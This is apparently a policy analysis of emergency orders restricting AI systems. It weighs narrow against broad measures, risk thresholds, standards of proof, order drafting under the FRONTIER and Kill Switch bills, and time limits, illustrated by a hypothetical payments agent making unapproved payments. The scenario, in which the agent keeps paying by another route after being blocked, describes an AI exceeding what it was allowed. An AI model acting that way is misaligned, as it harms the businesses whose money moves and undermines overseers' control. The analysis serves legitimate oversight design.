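The model adds up losses day by day, which is only right if each day's decision leaves the next day's choices open, and some decisions don't. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping the ability to choose differently later has value when an action is irreversible and its results are uncertain. According to *Metis AI* (2026), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck generalized this idea in 1994 by comparing an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option. Committing uses up the option, so a slightly positive expected value should not be enough to justify it.

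Publishing a model's weights is such a commitment. Suppose, again with invented figures, that publication has a 5 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and that a week of testing would cost $10 million and reveal the danger. The expected loss is $500 million from publishing now and $10 million from waiting a week. If the tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the expected loss from waiting would rise to $260 million, which is still less than from publishing now.

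The same reasoning counts against permanent restrictions. Destroying a model on preliminary evidence is as irreversible as publishing it. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) models pollution rules in which both the costs of regulating and the benefits of avoiding damage are sunk. A short suspension of a hosted model is mostly reversible, because the provider can restart it.

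Whether to wait for better information depends on how quickly it will arrive and how soon the harm could occur. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) examines this trade-off for climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but it is better to act early if they learn slowly and a tipping point may be close. In the payments case, both the learning and the harm could be quick. Calling the twelve businesses takes about an hour, and money that has left a customer's account may be out of reach by the evening.

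Economists also disagree about whether information about a technology's risks comes with time or only with use. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risks of a new technology as time passes, and concludes that society should adopt it gradually. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) objects that some harms show up only in use, so delaying adoption reveals nothing about them.

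In Gans's model, full adoption brings a benefit b in each of two periods, and there is a probability μ that it also does damage d, which is larger than b. Using the technology in the first period reveals any damage, so the planner can withdraw it before the second. If δ is the weight on the second period, adoption is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, or μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb).

(The 2024 manuscript prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its own payoff expression gives a plus.) If b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, then without learning the planner should adopt the technology only if the probability of damage is below 33 percent. With learning, the limit rises to 49 percent, because it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to find out whether the technology causes damage. If adoption is irreversible, the limit for full adoption falls to 21 percent.

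In an emergency, decision-makers need to know whether a shutdown would cut off the evidence. In the payments case it would not, since the evidence is already in the logs, at the banks and in the memories of the people who may have approved the payments. A fault that appears only under real use is harder to deal with, because shutting the system down stops the harm but may leave everyone just as uncertain when the order ends.

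Running the system for a few users is often a good compromise. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, harm to outsiders grows in proportion to the number of users, while the chance of learning something is (m/κ)^α, where m is the number of test users, κ is the number that guarantees an answer, and α is less than 1. Suppose κ is all 40,000 businesses and α is 0.25. A trial with 400 volunteers would then carry 1 percent of the harm of a full release and have a 32 percent chance of producing an answer. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a real example.

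Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. They recommend capping how fast a company may scale up a technology and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. They prove that such a cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. They assume that scaling up is irreversible, so the result fits published weights better than a hosted service. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) adds that the limit should change only when the regulator's beliefs do, a condition that would also suit emergency orders. Angry headlines or lobbying would then justify tightening or loosening an order only if they brought new evidence.

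### Starting narrow or starting broad

An official can begin with a narrow measure and escalate if necessary, or begin with a broad one and relax it. Suppose the investigation takes the same time either way. Starting narrow risks some extra harm on each of those days, and starting broad costs some extra service on each of them. The length of the investigation cancels out, and the threshold for p is the same as before. With p at 20 percent, a two-day investigation and the best response afterward, the expected losses over 30 days are:

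| | Harm of 100 a day | Harm of 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Start by disabling payments | 132 | 290 |
| Start by shutting down the agent | 158 | 212 |

A narrow measure is the better first step at the lower rate, followed by a shutdown of the agent if the fault proves real. At the higher rate, it is better to shut down the agent first and lift the shutdown if the alarm proves false.

Stopping and restarting a system may also have a one-off cost, however short the stop. Customers have to switch to a backup and back again, and some never return. If that cost is 50 in the payments case, disabling only payments first is better even at the higher rate of harm, as long as the company gets its answer within about 25 hours. It expects to reach the twelve businesses in one hour, so it should disable payments and make the calls before it considers a shutdown.

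The choice also depends on what the 70 percent means. The payment block might stop 70 percent of the bad payments each day, or it might have a 70 percent chance of stopping all of them and a 30 percent chance of stopping none because the agent has another route. The expected loss on the first day is the same, but in the second case the banks can probably tell within an hour whether payments are still arriving, so the company could disable payments, check with the banks, and shut down the agent only if the block has failed. If the chance of another route doesn't depend on whether the fault is real, this plan loses about 17 over the first two days at the higher rate, against 44 for an immediate shutdown.

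Starting with a narrow measure is a poor choice, though, if nobody could tell whether it was working or if a single failure would be a disaster.

Either plan can stall after the first step. A company that starts with a narrow measure may keep asking for one more piece of evidence before it does something expensive. An official who starts with a broad order may be slow to relax it, because whoever lifts it will be blamed for the next incident, while other people bear the burden of keeping it in place. It helps to write down the next step in advance, for example that the company will suspend the agent if any bank reports another unapproved payment after 10 a.m.

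### Too little protection, or too much

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks think the principle is too weak. Barnett and colleagues argue that regulating dangerous AI after its release would require much more invasive measures and might be impossible. An official who always chooses the smallest measure could spend the only week when action would help on measures that fail.

The principle does not require choosing a measure that leaves too much danger, since such a measure is not effective enough to qualify. The model also supports drastic action on slight evidence when the stakes are high enough. If the harm were $1 trillion a day and the other figures stayed the same, a shutdown would be better than disabling payments at any probability above about 1 in 15,000. Barnett and colleagues also defend early oversight of AI development partly as a way to minimize government intrusion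 later, which is an argument about the least restrictive measure. Their objection is stronger against emergency powers themselves, because a danger that builds up over years may never look imminent until it is too late to stop. Emergency powers therefore cannot replace ordinary regulation.

Critics of precaution worry that the same arithmetic can justify anything. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), on safety cases for AI, notes that if there were even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. If H is infinite, every measure that stops less than all of the harm has an infinite expected loss, so the arithmetic can no longer rank a payment block against a shutdown. Someone could also use the argument to oppose a shutdown, by claiming that shutting down an AI model used for vaccine research carries a tiny chance of a catastrophic pandemic.

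One reply is to insist on a minimum probability. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes such a rule for the welfare of AI systems, under which precautions are required only above some probability of sentience and should impose relatively little burden. But it also points out that people can't apply this rule with confidence if they can't say with confidence whether a system is above the threshold.

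That problem remains for catastrophic risks. Officials can at least work out how likely the catastrophe would have to be to justify the order, and then explain why they think it is likelier than that, rather than invent a probability. Other experts can challenge a claim such as "We think the chance is above 1 in 15,000." Officials should also count the serious risks of intervening, and prefer measures they can reverse while they look for better evidence.

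Another approach is to treat some outcomes as unacceptable without weighing them against other considerations. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of "red lines" for AI to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints. A red line saves time in an emergency because people have already agreed that the outcome is intolerable. They still have to decide how much evidence of an approaching breach is enough to act on.

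Safety law also has a middle position, which Teichmann finds in the EU's AI Act. It deliberately favors safety by requiring companies to reduce a risk until any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. If "grossly disproportionate" meant that the extra cost of a shutdown was at least three times the extra harm it was expected to prevent, the threshold in the payments case would fall from 66 to 22 percent at the lower rate of harm. Disabling payments would still be the right choice at 20 percent, just below that threshold.

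### Risk thresholds for AI

Deciding how much risk is too much is easier before an emergency than during one. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI developers signed commitments on the subject, and many companies have since published frameworks with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards or a pause.

These thresholds seldom give a value for p or H. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), most use a model's capabilities as a proxy for risk. Many developers also measure only the risk that a model adds to a baseline, and their baselines differ. One framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) accounts for irreversibility by counting only "instantaneous or irremediable" outcomes as catastrophic.

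In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate such thresholds into expected harm. For cyberattacks, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate this with and without AI and take the difference, then adjust it for how the developer releases the model. Open public access to a hosted model counts as 1, vetted access counts as less, and published weights can count as more.

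Under the central assumptions of Anterola and colleagues, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. That implies public access would add about $67 billion of harm a year, or some $180 million a day. These figures are only illustrative, because the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and their estimate of existing cybercrime damage ranges from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They found too little evidence to set any number for biological weapons.

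Their method is still useful for choosing between measures because it shows that a model can be too dangerous for the public but acceptable for vetted users. Before ordering a shutdown, an official with such an estimate could ask whether restricting access would be enough.

Anterola and colleagues base the trigger for stronger safeguards on a test instead of the dollar estimates. The test is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Earlier models never completed it, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 3 to 56 percent. Anterola and colleagues would therefore require stronger safeguards only when the lower end of this range is above zero, so that the decision does not depend on one noisy result.

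As written, the rule does not achieve this. With the statistical method they chose, the lower end of the interval is above zero as soon as the model succeeds once. Requiring a lower end above 5 percent would mean at least three successes in ten attempts. They avoided such a threshold because someone would have to justify it, but a rule triggered by a single success also needs justifying. That rule may be reasonable if the safeguards impose little burden, but it would be a weak basis for taking a popular model offline.

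### How much evidence is enough

A standard of proof works like a minimum value of p. In an ordinary American civil case, the side with the burden of proof must show that its account is more likely than not, a probability above 50 percent. If an official had to prove the payments fault to that standard, the agent would keep running when the probability of a fault was 20 percent. At the higher rate of harm, the expected loss would be 200 a day, compared with 22 under a shutdown.

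Judges already use a more flexible approach for temporary orders. In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a court should grant a preliminary injunction if

P × Hₚ > (1 − P) × H_d.

Here P is the probability that the plaintiff will win, Hₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the court refuses the injunction, and H_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the court grants it. The formula counts the defendant's harm only if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. An order against a widely used AI system also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, so the harm it causes should count even when the danger is real.

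European courts also accept incomplete evidence, within limits. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies this case law to AI, cites the European Court of Justice's judgment in *Monsanto Agricoltura Italia* (2003). Under that judgment, authorities may restrict a product when studies are too inconclusive to establish a risk to public health but real harm remains likely if the risk materializes. The restrictions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and they cannot rest on a purely hypothetical view of the risk. In *Toolex* (2000), the court accepted Sweden's restrictions on the solvent trichloroethylene even though researchers could not say what level of exposure was dangerous.

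The two main American bills of July 2026 would lead to different results at 20 percent. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary of commerce to find a "foreseeable and material risk", and the secretary could be confident that the risk exists while doubting that the harm will happen. A final order needs a written finding with its factual basis. If the developer asks for a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence", which the bill does not define, supports the provisional order. The bill tells outside verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both, but it does not require the secretary to do so before issuing an emergency order.

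The AI Kill Switch Act requires a finding that an incident has already occurred, so the secretary of homeland security could not act on a 20 percent chance of one, however large the losses might be.

A better rule would require more evidence for a more burdensome measure and less when the possible harm is greater. In the payments case, a few credible complaints would justify disabling payments for a day. A shutdown would need some estimate of how much money was leaving the accounts, and a month-long shutdown would need the results of an investigation.

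Some harms have no agreed numerical value. Teichmann notes that the AI Act sets no numerical limits for discrimination or loss of privacy, and no formula can determine how many hours of bookkeeping are worth one exposed medical record. In the case of the leaking assistant, officials would have to make such comparisons in words.

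## Writing the order so that it covers no more than it must

Once an official has chosen a measure, the order must describe it in words that a company's engineers can carry out. A company ordered to "stop unsafe payments" may switch off everything to be sure of complying if it cannot tell which payments are unsafe. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill that would give emergency powers to the secretary of commerce, violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could mean ten years in prison. With penalties this heavy, companies will often respond to a vague order by stopping more than the official intended.

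### What an order can cover

Section 8 of the bill, on emergency orders, is the most detailed American template. It allows an order to restrict all or any part of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and to single out particular people, purposes or channels of access. The bill does not list functions or places, but "any part" is broad enough to include them.

Choosing which model and version the order covers is difficult. An order against "the payment agent" also stops earlier versions that worked properly, while an order against Sunday's update alone lets the company release another update with the same fault on Tuesday. Limiting the order to one function usually narrows it most, provided the software keeps its functions separate.

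An order can distinguish only between users whom the company can tell apart. The Commerce Department overlooked this when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals. An order is safer if it uses categories that already exist in the company's records, such as business accounts.

Restricting use by purpose is harder still, because a model receives a request without the reason for it. A chemistry teacher and a poisoner may type the same question. This kind of restriction works best when customers have signed up for a specific use, such as checking drug doses.

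Place can mean where the user is, where the servers are or where the harm occurs, so an order has to specify which. The channel of access matters because people may use the same model through the developer's app, through other companies' software or as a download. Closing one channel achieves little if a malicious user can move to another.

The bill defines deployment as making a model available to third parties, and it excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An order that suspends only deployment would therefore let outside experts keep testing the model, which could help investigators. To stop an internal test like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in, the secretary has to restrict development or internal use as well.

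### Making the restriction depend on a safeguard

Section 8 also lets an order depend on specified facts, including whether a safeguard is in place. For example, an order could allow internal tests of a model's hacking skills only on machines with no route to the internet.

A conditional order becomes less restrictive as soon as the company installs the required safeguard, without a new decision from the secretary, so the company has a reason to install it quickly. But the company will usually be the first to judge whether it has met the condition, so the order should set one that is easy to check, such as disconnecting a machine from the internet, rather than one open to dispute, such as "adequate monitoring." The order should also not require a particular technique if others would work equally well.

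### What the order must contain

Under section 8, every emergency order must include:

- the developer and the model or models it covers;
- the acts, practices or circumstances that create the danger, described "with reasonable particularity";
- the preliminary basis for a provisional order, or the full written finding for a final one;
- the restrictions;
- a timeline for compliance;
- the criteria for lifting the order;
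- any corrective action by the developer that could remove the imminent risk.

The description of the danger is the most important part of an order for keeping it narrow, because anyone can compare it with the restrictions. If an official writes that the danger comes from an AI agent's payment tool but also stops the agent from reading invoices, the official has to explain why.

Setting different deadlines for different customers can also reduce the burden. An order takes effect when the developer receives it, but the secretary could require most customers' access to end within minutes and give hospitals six hours to switch to a backup. The extra time only makes sense if the hospitals' use is not itself the danger.

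The secretary may issue an order even if a corrective action is available, so a developer cannot hold off an order by promising a repair. For the same reason, an easy repair does not by itself rule out a broad order.

### Modified and derived models

Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers any model made by changing the named model's weights. The bill's examples are fine-tuning (further training for a particular task), reinforcement learning (training with rewards), quantization (storing the weights less precisely), pruning (removing some of them) and merging with another model. The order also covers models developed after it takes effect if their training relies "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations (the patterns of numbers it computes between input and output).

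Without this rule, a developer could easily get around an order by fine-tuning the model for an hour and releasing it under a new name, or by training another model to imitate the old one's answers.

But the rule can also keep a repaired model out of service. Suppose Sunday's update changed the weights of the model behind the payment agent, and engineers fix the fault by retraining the model. The repaired model is a modification of the restricted one, so the order covers it too. The version from before Sunday could normally return to service, because it is not a modification of the faulty one. An order should therefore state when a repaired version may go into service.

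How much harm the rule does depends on what the order restricts. If the company later trains a spam filter largely on the agent's outputs, the rule extends the order to the filter. An order suspending the agent completely would then also suspend the filter, which cannot send money, while an order banning only payments without human approval would not affect it.

The bill does not define "in substantial part", so a developer that uses one model to write training material for many others may not know which of them an order covers. The rule also does not automatically cover a separate model that the company trained on the agent's outputs before the order, even if that model has the same fault, though the secretary can name it in the order or add it later. An order would probably not bind someone with no link to the developer who fine-tunes a downloaded copy.

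### No express duty to start narrow

The July text does not expressly require the secretary of commerce to choose the narrowest effective measure at the outset. The closest provision requires the secretary to rescind part of an order if the activity this would allow no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, or never did.

This rule could be quite strong when combined with the power to make restrictions depend on safeguards. If payments are safe whenever a bank confirms them with the customer, the developer can argue that the secretary must lift the order for confirmed payments. The bill sets no waiting period, so if an order was too broad when it was signed, the secretary would have to start narrowing it that day. A court might conclude that the secretary should have written it more narrowly to begin with.

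Relying on this rule is still worse than having a duty from the start. The developer would often have to apply for partial rescission, and the secretary has 14 days to answer. In the payments case, an unnecessary shutdown would cost the businesses $280 million in that time, against $14 million if the order had disabled only payments. The rule's only test is also whether the freed activity would be dangerous, not whether removing the last part of the danger is worth the burden on everyone else.

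One sentence would fix the first problem: "The secretary shall impose the least restrictive measure that would adequately reduce the risk." It is unclear whether the revised bill contains anything similar. Targeted News Service reported that Representative Trahan promised the full text after her November summary. Hashim and colleagues do not describe the terms of an emergency order. A summary may not show them either, since the one her office published for the July version left out the rule on modified and derived models.

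### Proportionate action under the Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, the other U.S. House bill from July, does limit the choice of measure from the start by requiring action proportionate to the incident's "nature and immediacy".

This wording leaves out part of the principle because it compares the measure with the incident but doesn't mention the burden on users or milder alternatives. A secretary could defend a full shutdown as proportionate to a very serious incident even if disabling one function would have ended it.

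The bill also does not list what an order must contain, as section 8 does. The secretary must report the determination, the actions ordered and the company's name to Congress, but the order itself need not explain where the danger lies or what would end the restrictions. Without that explanation, the company will find it hard to show that the order is disproportionate.

The Kill Switch Act has stronger rules for what happens after an order. As soon as practicable, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry, tell operators and users how the order might affect them, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. The secretary must then verify compliance through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act contains none of these duties. It requires the secretary to send every order to Congress within three days but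 to publish only final orders, so customers might get no warning of a provisional order.

Preserving the weights lets investigators study the fault and lets the company restart the model if the alarm was false. In the payments case, though, some of the best evidence may be in the update's code and the instructions sent to banks, which the words "model weights and telemetry" may not cover. An order should name such records. It should also limit how long the company must keep them, because they contain the financial details of 40,000 businesses and the bill sets no end date.

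Confirmation and audits show whether the company carried out the order, but not necessarily whether the order worked. A company can truthfully confirm that it has disabled the payment tool while the agent keeps making payments through a bank's website.

### How mistakes in scope come to light

An order can be too broad in one respect and too narrow in another. The table gives examples from the payments case.

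| Dimension | Too broad | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Includes the earlier version, which worked | Names only Sunday's update, and the next one has the same fault |
| Function | Stops bookkeeping as well as payments | Disables the payment tool but leaves the agent able to pay through a bank's website |
| Users | Includes businesses that never received the update | Covers only the twelve businesses that complained |
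| Purpose | Bans all "financial use", including reading invoices | Covers payments to suppliers but not wages |
| Place | Includes countries where the agent cannot make payments | Covers American businesses but not their foreign branches |
| Channel | Closes every app that uses the agent, even those that cannot send payments | Closes the company's website but not the connection to accounting software |
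| Development and internal use | Stops engineers from testing a repair | Lets the company's own finance staff keep using the faulty agent |

Customers usually notice when an order is too broad. Businesses that lose their bookkeeping service will complain within hours, and the company has good reason to pass their complaints on. Overly broad limits on development are noticed less, because people outside the company don't miss a repair or product they have never seen.

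An order that is too narrow can appear to work because the company reports that it has complied and complaints about lost service stop, even though the harm continues by another route. To detect this, an official has to measure the harm directly, for example by asking banks whether they are still receiving payments from the agent. If a single failure could be a disaster, the official should instead have experts try to get around the restriction in a safe test environment.

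### An order for the payments case

Suppose the suspicious payments amount to $1 billion a day and the company refuses to disable them while it investigates. The invented order below contains everything section 8 requires and adds the follow-up duties from the Kill Switch Act. Suppose also that a law allows both and that the official has made the necessary preliminary finding.

*Provisional order to the company, served on Monday at 10 a.m.*

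1. **Model.** This order covers the version of the agent installed on Sunday night and any modified version, through every channel of access. It does not cover other products that cannot send payments.
2. **Danger.** The company's logs show thousands of payments above $10,000 with no recorded approval. Twelve businesses have complained about payments that nobody approved. If the fault is real, losses may reach $1 billion a day.
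3. **Restriction.** By 10:15 a.m., the company must block all payment instructions from the agent on its own servers. By 10:30, it must revoke all bank passwords and access keys that the agent holds.
4. **Exemptions.** The agent may still read invoices, keep accounts and prepare lists of payments for people to make themselves. Engineers may test the agent and any repair with simulated bank accounts.
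5. **Safeguard.** The agent may submit a payment if the bank holds it until a named employee of the business confirms it directly with the bank. One confirmation may cover a whole list, such as a month's wages. The company must use a separate access key that permits only such payments.
6. **Escalation.** If a bank reports that the agent sent any other payment instruction after 10:30, the company must suspend the whole agent within 15 minutes of learning of the report.
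7. **Records and notice.** The company must preserve the model's weights, the logs, the update's code and all payment instructions for 90 days. By 11 a.m., it must tell customers what has stopped and how to pay by hand, and confirm to the official that it has complied. The official will check this against the banks' records.
8. **Correction and end.** The official will lift the order if the evidence shows that people approved the payments, or if the company shows that a repaired or earlier version reliably waits for approval. Otherwise, the order lapses on Wednesday at 10 a.m. unless the official renews it.

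The safeguard works whether the fault is in the agent or in the approval log, because the bank relies on neither. It requires the bank's cooperation, and businesses whose banks cannot hold payments this way will have to pay by hand for two days.

The deadlines are short because the half hour before 10:30 could cost about $21 million if the fault is real. The escalation clause requires the company to suspend the agent, without waiting for a second order, if the agent turns out to have another way to pay. Otherwise, the businesses keep their bookkeeping, and the order costs them at most about $2 million over two days, compared with $40 million for a shutdown.

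## Setting the end date and the conditions for lifting

The order in the payments case lapses, or ends automatically, on Wednesday at 10 a.m. unless the official renews it for a further limited period. The official will lift it sooner if the alarm proves false or the company has a safe version ready. Lifting all or part of an order early is called rescission. If a law lacks a rule for lapse, renewal or rescission, an order can outlast the danger or end while the danger is still there.

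### End dates, lifting conditions and reviews

A restriction with a fixed end date ends even if officials lose interest or leave office. But someone has to choose the date at the start, when they know least. In the payments case, investigators might discover by Monday noon that only the approval log was broken, and the businesses would then needlessly go without automatic payments for almost two more days. Or the restriction might end on Wednesday before anyone has found the fault.

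A condition for lifting ties the order to the danger, but it works only if somebody checks whether the company has met it. An official who writes "until the agent is safe" can always ask for one more test, and a company that cannot find the cause of a fault may never meet the condition.

A duty of periodic review requires someone to reconsider the order, but the reviewer can leave it in place every time. The EU's hormone ban, for example, has stayed provisional for more than twenty years under such a duty.

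If nobody acts, an end date stops the restriction, whereas a lifting condition or a duty of review alone lets it continue. A well-designed order therefore needs a condition that can end it early, a date that ends it by default, and a real review before anyone extends that date.

### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, a provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restrictions in place, the secretary of commerce must issue a final order, with a full written finding, before the provisional order lapses. The final order lapses after 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that time.

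Suppose the secretary makes the necessary determination in the payments case and serves the order on Monday, day 0. If the company waits until the last moment to ask for a hearing, the timetable looks like this.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 10 | Last day for the company to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the secretary to decide the matter after that hearing |
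| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 135 | A final order issued on day 45 lapses, unless the secretary has renewed it |
| 225 | A first renewal of 90 days ends, and the secretary may renew again |

The bill does not limit the number of renewals. Three full renewals would extend the order to day 405. On the invented figures used earlier, by day 135 blocking payments would cost the businesses $135 million and a shutdown would cost them $2.7 billion.

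A company can shorten the first stage by asking for a hearing at once, because the provisional order also lapses seven days after the secretary decides the matter. If the company applies on day 0, the secretary must decide by day 30, and the provisional order ends by day 37.

The secretary cannot avoid the written finding by issuing a new provisional order every six weeks, because a second one against the same activity must rest on "materially different" facts. This is a good rule against abuse, but it gives the secretary a reason to keep an order in place, because a provisional order lifted on day 5 cannot be imposed again on the same evidence.

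For the same reason, the two-day order in the payments case would be hard to issue under the bill. Section 8 has no procedure for renewing a provisional order and does not mention a period shorter than 45 days. The secretary might get around this through the criteria for lifting the order, which every order must state. One criterion could be that Wednesday morning has arrived and the secretary has not recorded in writing why the danger may still exist. It would be simpler for the bill to let the secretary choose a shorter period and extend it, up to a total of 45 days.

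The secretary must lift an order, in whole or in part, if its stated criteria are met or if the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. So a company that repairs its model in a way the order did not foresee can still get the restrictions lifted.

A company may apply for this at any time. The secretary has 14 days to answer and must explain any refusal in writing, but the bill attaches no consequence to a late answer. The secretary may also summarily reject a repeat application that brings no substantial new facts, so a company gains little by applying before it has test results. Unless a company applies, the secretary has no scheduled duty to review an order between renewals, which can be 90 days apart.

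### No end date in the Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House text of the AI Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an emergency order. It also has no renewal rule, periodic review or criteria for lifting an order. The secretary of homeland security could write an end date into an order, but the bill does not require one.

The company would have 48 hours from the date of the order to ask the secretary to reconsider, and 60 days from that date to ask a court to review it. Neither deadline changes if the danger ends later. If the company in the payments case finishes its repair on day 70, both deadlines will have passed. It can still ask the secretary to lift the order, but the bill does not require the secretary to answer. If it restarts payments without permission, it risks a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

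The requirement that an order be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident helps the company only a little. The company could argue that an indefinite order is disproportionate because the incident becomes less immediate over time, but it would have to do so in the first 60 days, possibly before it had repaired anything.

### Ninety-day orders for power plants

Time limits like those in the FRONTIER Act already exist in American energy law. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the secretary of energy order power plants to run during a war or an emergency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act*, an order that may conflict with environmental rules can last up to 90 days, and the Department of Energy can renew it for as long as it considers the order necessary to meet the emergency. Although these orders keep power plants running rather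 than stop AI systems, they are a test of whether a renewable 90-day limit keeps an emergency measure short.

Consumers Energy, a Michigan utility, planned to close its J.H. Campbell coal plant on 31 May 2025. Eight days before that date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay available. *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (Kranz, 2026) traces how the department's reasons then changed. The first order cited a regional electricity shortage and high demand expected that summer. In August, one day before that order expired, the department issued a second. It also cited demand in other seasons and a forecast of rapid growth in AI data centers, and the department expected the emergency conditions to continue in later years. A third order in November gave very similar reasons.

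Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, asked the Department of Energy to reconsider its fourth order keeping a Michigan coal plant open, issued in February 2026, and objected to the fifth in May. The department issued the seventh on 13 November (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). In *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026), the department wrote that the conditions behind the original order "persist" and pointed to a severe cold spell the previous winter. If the seventh order runs to its end on 12 February 2027, the seven 90-day orders will have covered 630 days, and an emergency that began with one summer's demand will have reached into a second winter.

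In May 2025, besides Campbell, the department ordered two oil and gas units at Pennsylvania's Eddystone station to stay open. The latest extension runs to 18 February 2027, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical Generation Available in Mid-Atlantic* (2026). In December 2025 it ordered four more coal plants to stay open, each for the maximum period. POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* counts more orders and extensions since May 2025 than in any comparable period in the past two decades.

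The department argues that the renewals have worked, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright credits plants such as Campbell with preventing blackouts and probably saving lives. But Howland (2026), in *How much electricity are 202(c) power plants producing?*, found that two of the six plants ordered to stay open in 2025 generated no electricity in the first quarter of 2026. By June a third plant was offline for repairs. The two idle plants may still be useful as reserves, but the third could not prevent a blackout while it was under repair. Anyone who renews an emergency measure should have to show that it still serves its purpose.

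The cost of the Campbell orders is in dispute. Kranz cites a net cost of $53 million for the first 90 days, from a brief by the order's opponents. Earthjustice, which represents some of them, cites the owner as saying more than $600,000 a day. But Canary Media reported that the owner's lawyer told the court the net cost had been $43 million so far. By November 2026 the owner said it had spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open. The lower figures are net of income, which may explain part of the gap.

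### What the court decided

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the first Campbell order on 11 September 2026 in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The vote was 3–0 (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*).

Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that section 202(c) applies when an inadequate electricity supply creates a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. The government had previously used the power for short crises, such as blackouts caused by war or extreme weather. The power was not a substitute for the states' long-term planning. Consumers Energy had spent several years planning and seeking approval for Campbell's closure, and Michigan's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the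 plan to replace the plant.

The order had lapsed in August 2025, more than a year before the ruling, and the department had replaced it several times. Two months after losing, the department issued the seventh order. In December the court rejected the department's request to overturn the ruling (Howland, 2026, *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision*).

The department's own reviews were also late. The Department of Energy answered objections to the first Eddystone order on 10 January 2026 and to the second on 5 March, in two documents both titled *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). Both Eddystone orders had lapsed months earlier. A series of short orders can therefore be harder to challenge than one long order, because each ends before anyone has finished reviewing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a reviewer should be able to examine the latest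 renewal together with the orders before it.

### Why emergency measures last

Whether a time limit works depends partly on how officials describe the danger. An order that deals with a storm has no purpose once the storm ends, but a general shortage of power plants can last for years, so an official can find the same emergency every 90 days.

The FRONTIER Act has this weakness because its definition of an imminent risk includes any present risk. A hosted model that could help someone build a biological weapon will probably still be able to do so in 90 days, so the secretary could truthfully repeat the same finding at every renewal. The workplace test for imminence would work better because the secretary would have to show at each renewal that ordinary procedures still could not deal with the danger, even though officials had pursued them diligently since the first order. The secretary could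 easily show this on day 45 but would find it much harder by day 405.

The pressure to lift an order also depends on who bears the loss. Consumers Energy joined the Campbell case to protect its right to recover the costs from electricity customers, so it had less reason to fight the order than a company that had to pay them itself. An AI developer under a shutdown order loses revenue every day and will usually press to have it lifted. The pressure is weaker if the order mainly hurts the developer's customers, or if it stops research that nobody outside the company knows about.

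A renewal requirement also does little if one person can satisfy it with a signature. Under the National Emergencies Act, a president's declaration of emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds majority in both houses. Kranz quotes Justice Neil Gorsuch, who called this "a one-way ratchet". The emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 was still in force more than 45 years later.

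Sunset clauses, which give a law an expiry date, have a somewhat better record when a legislature has to vote. In 2001 Congress set an end date for 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act, which forced it to decide later whether to keep them. After debating them, it added some safeguards and made 14 permanent. It extended the other two several times, and they lapsed in 2020.

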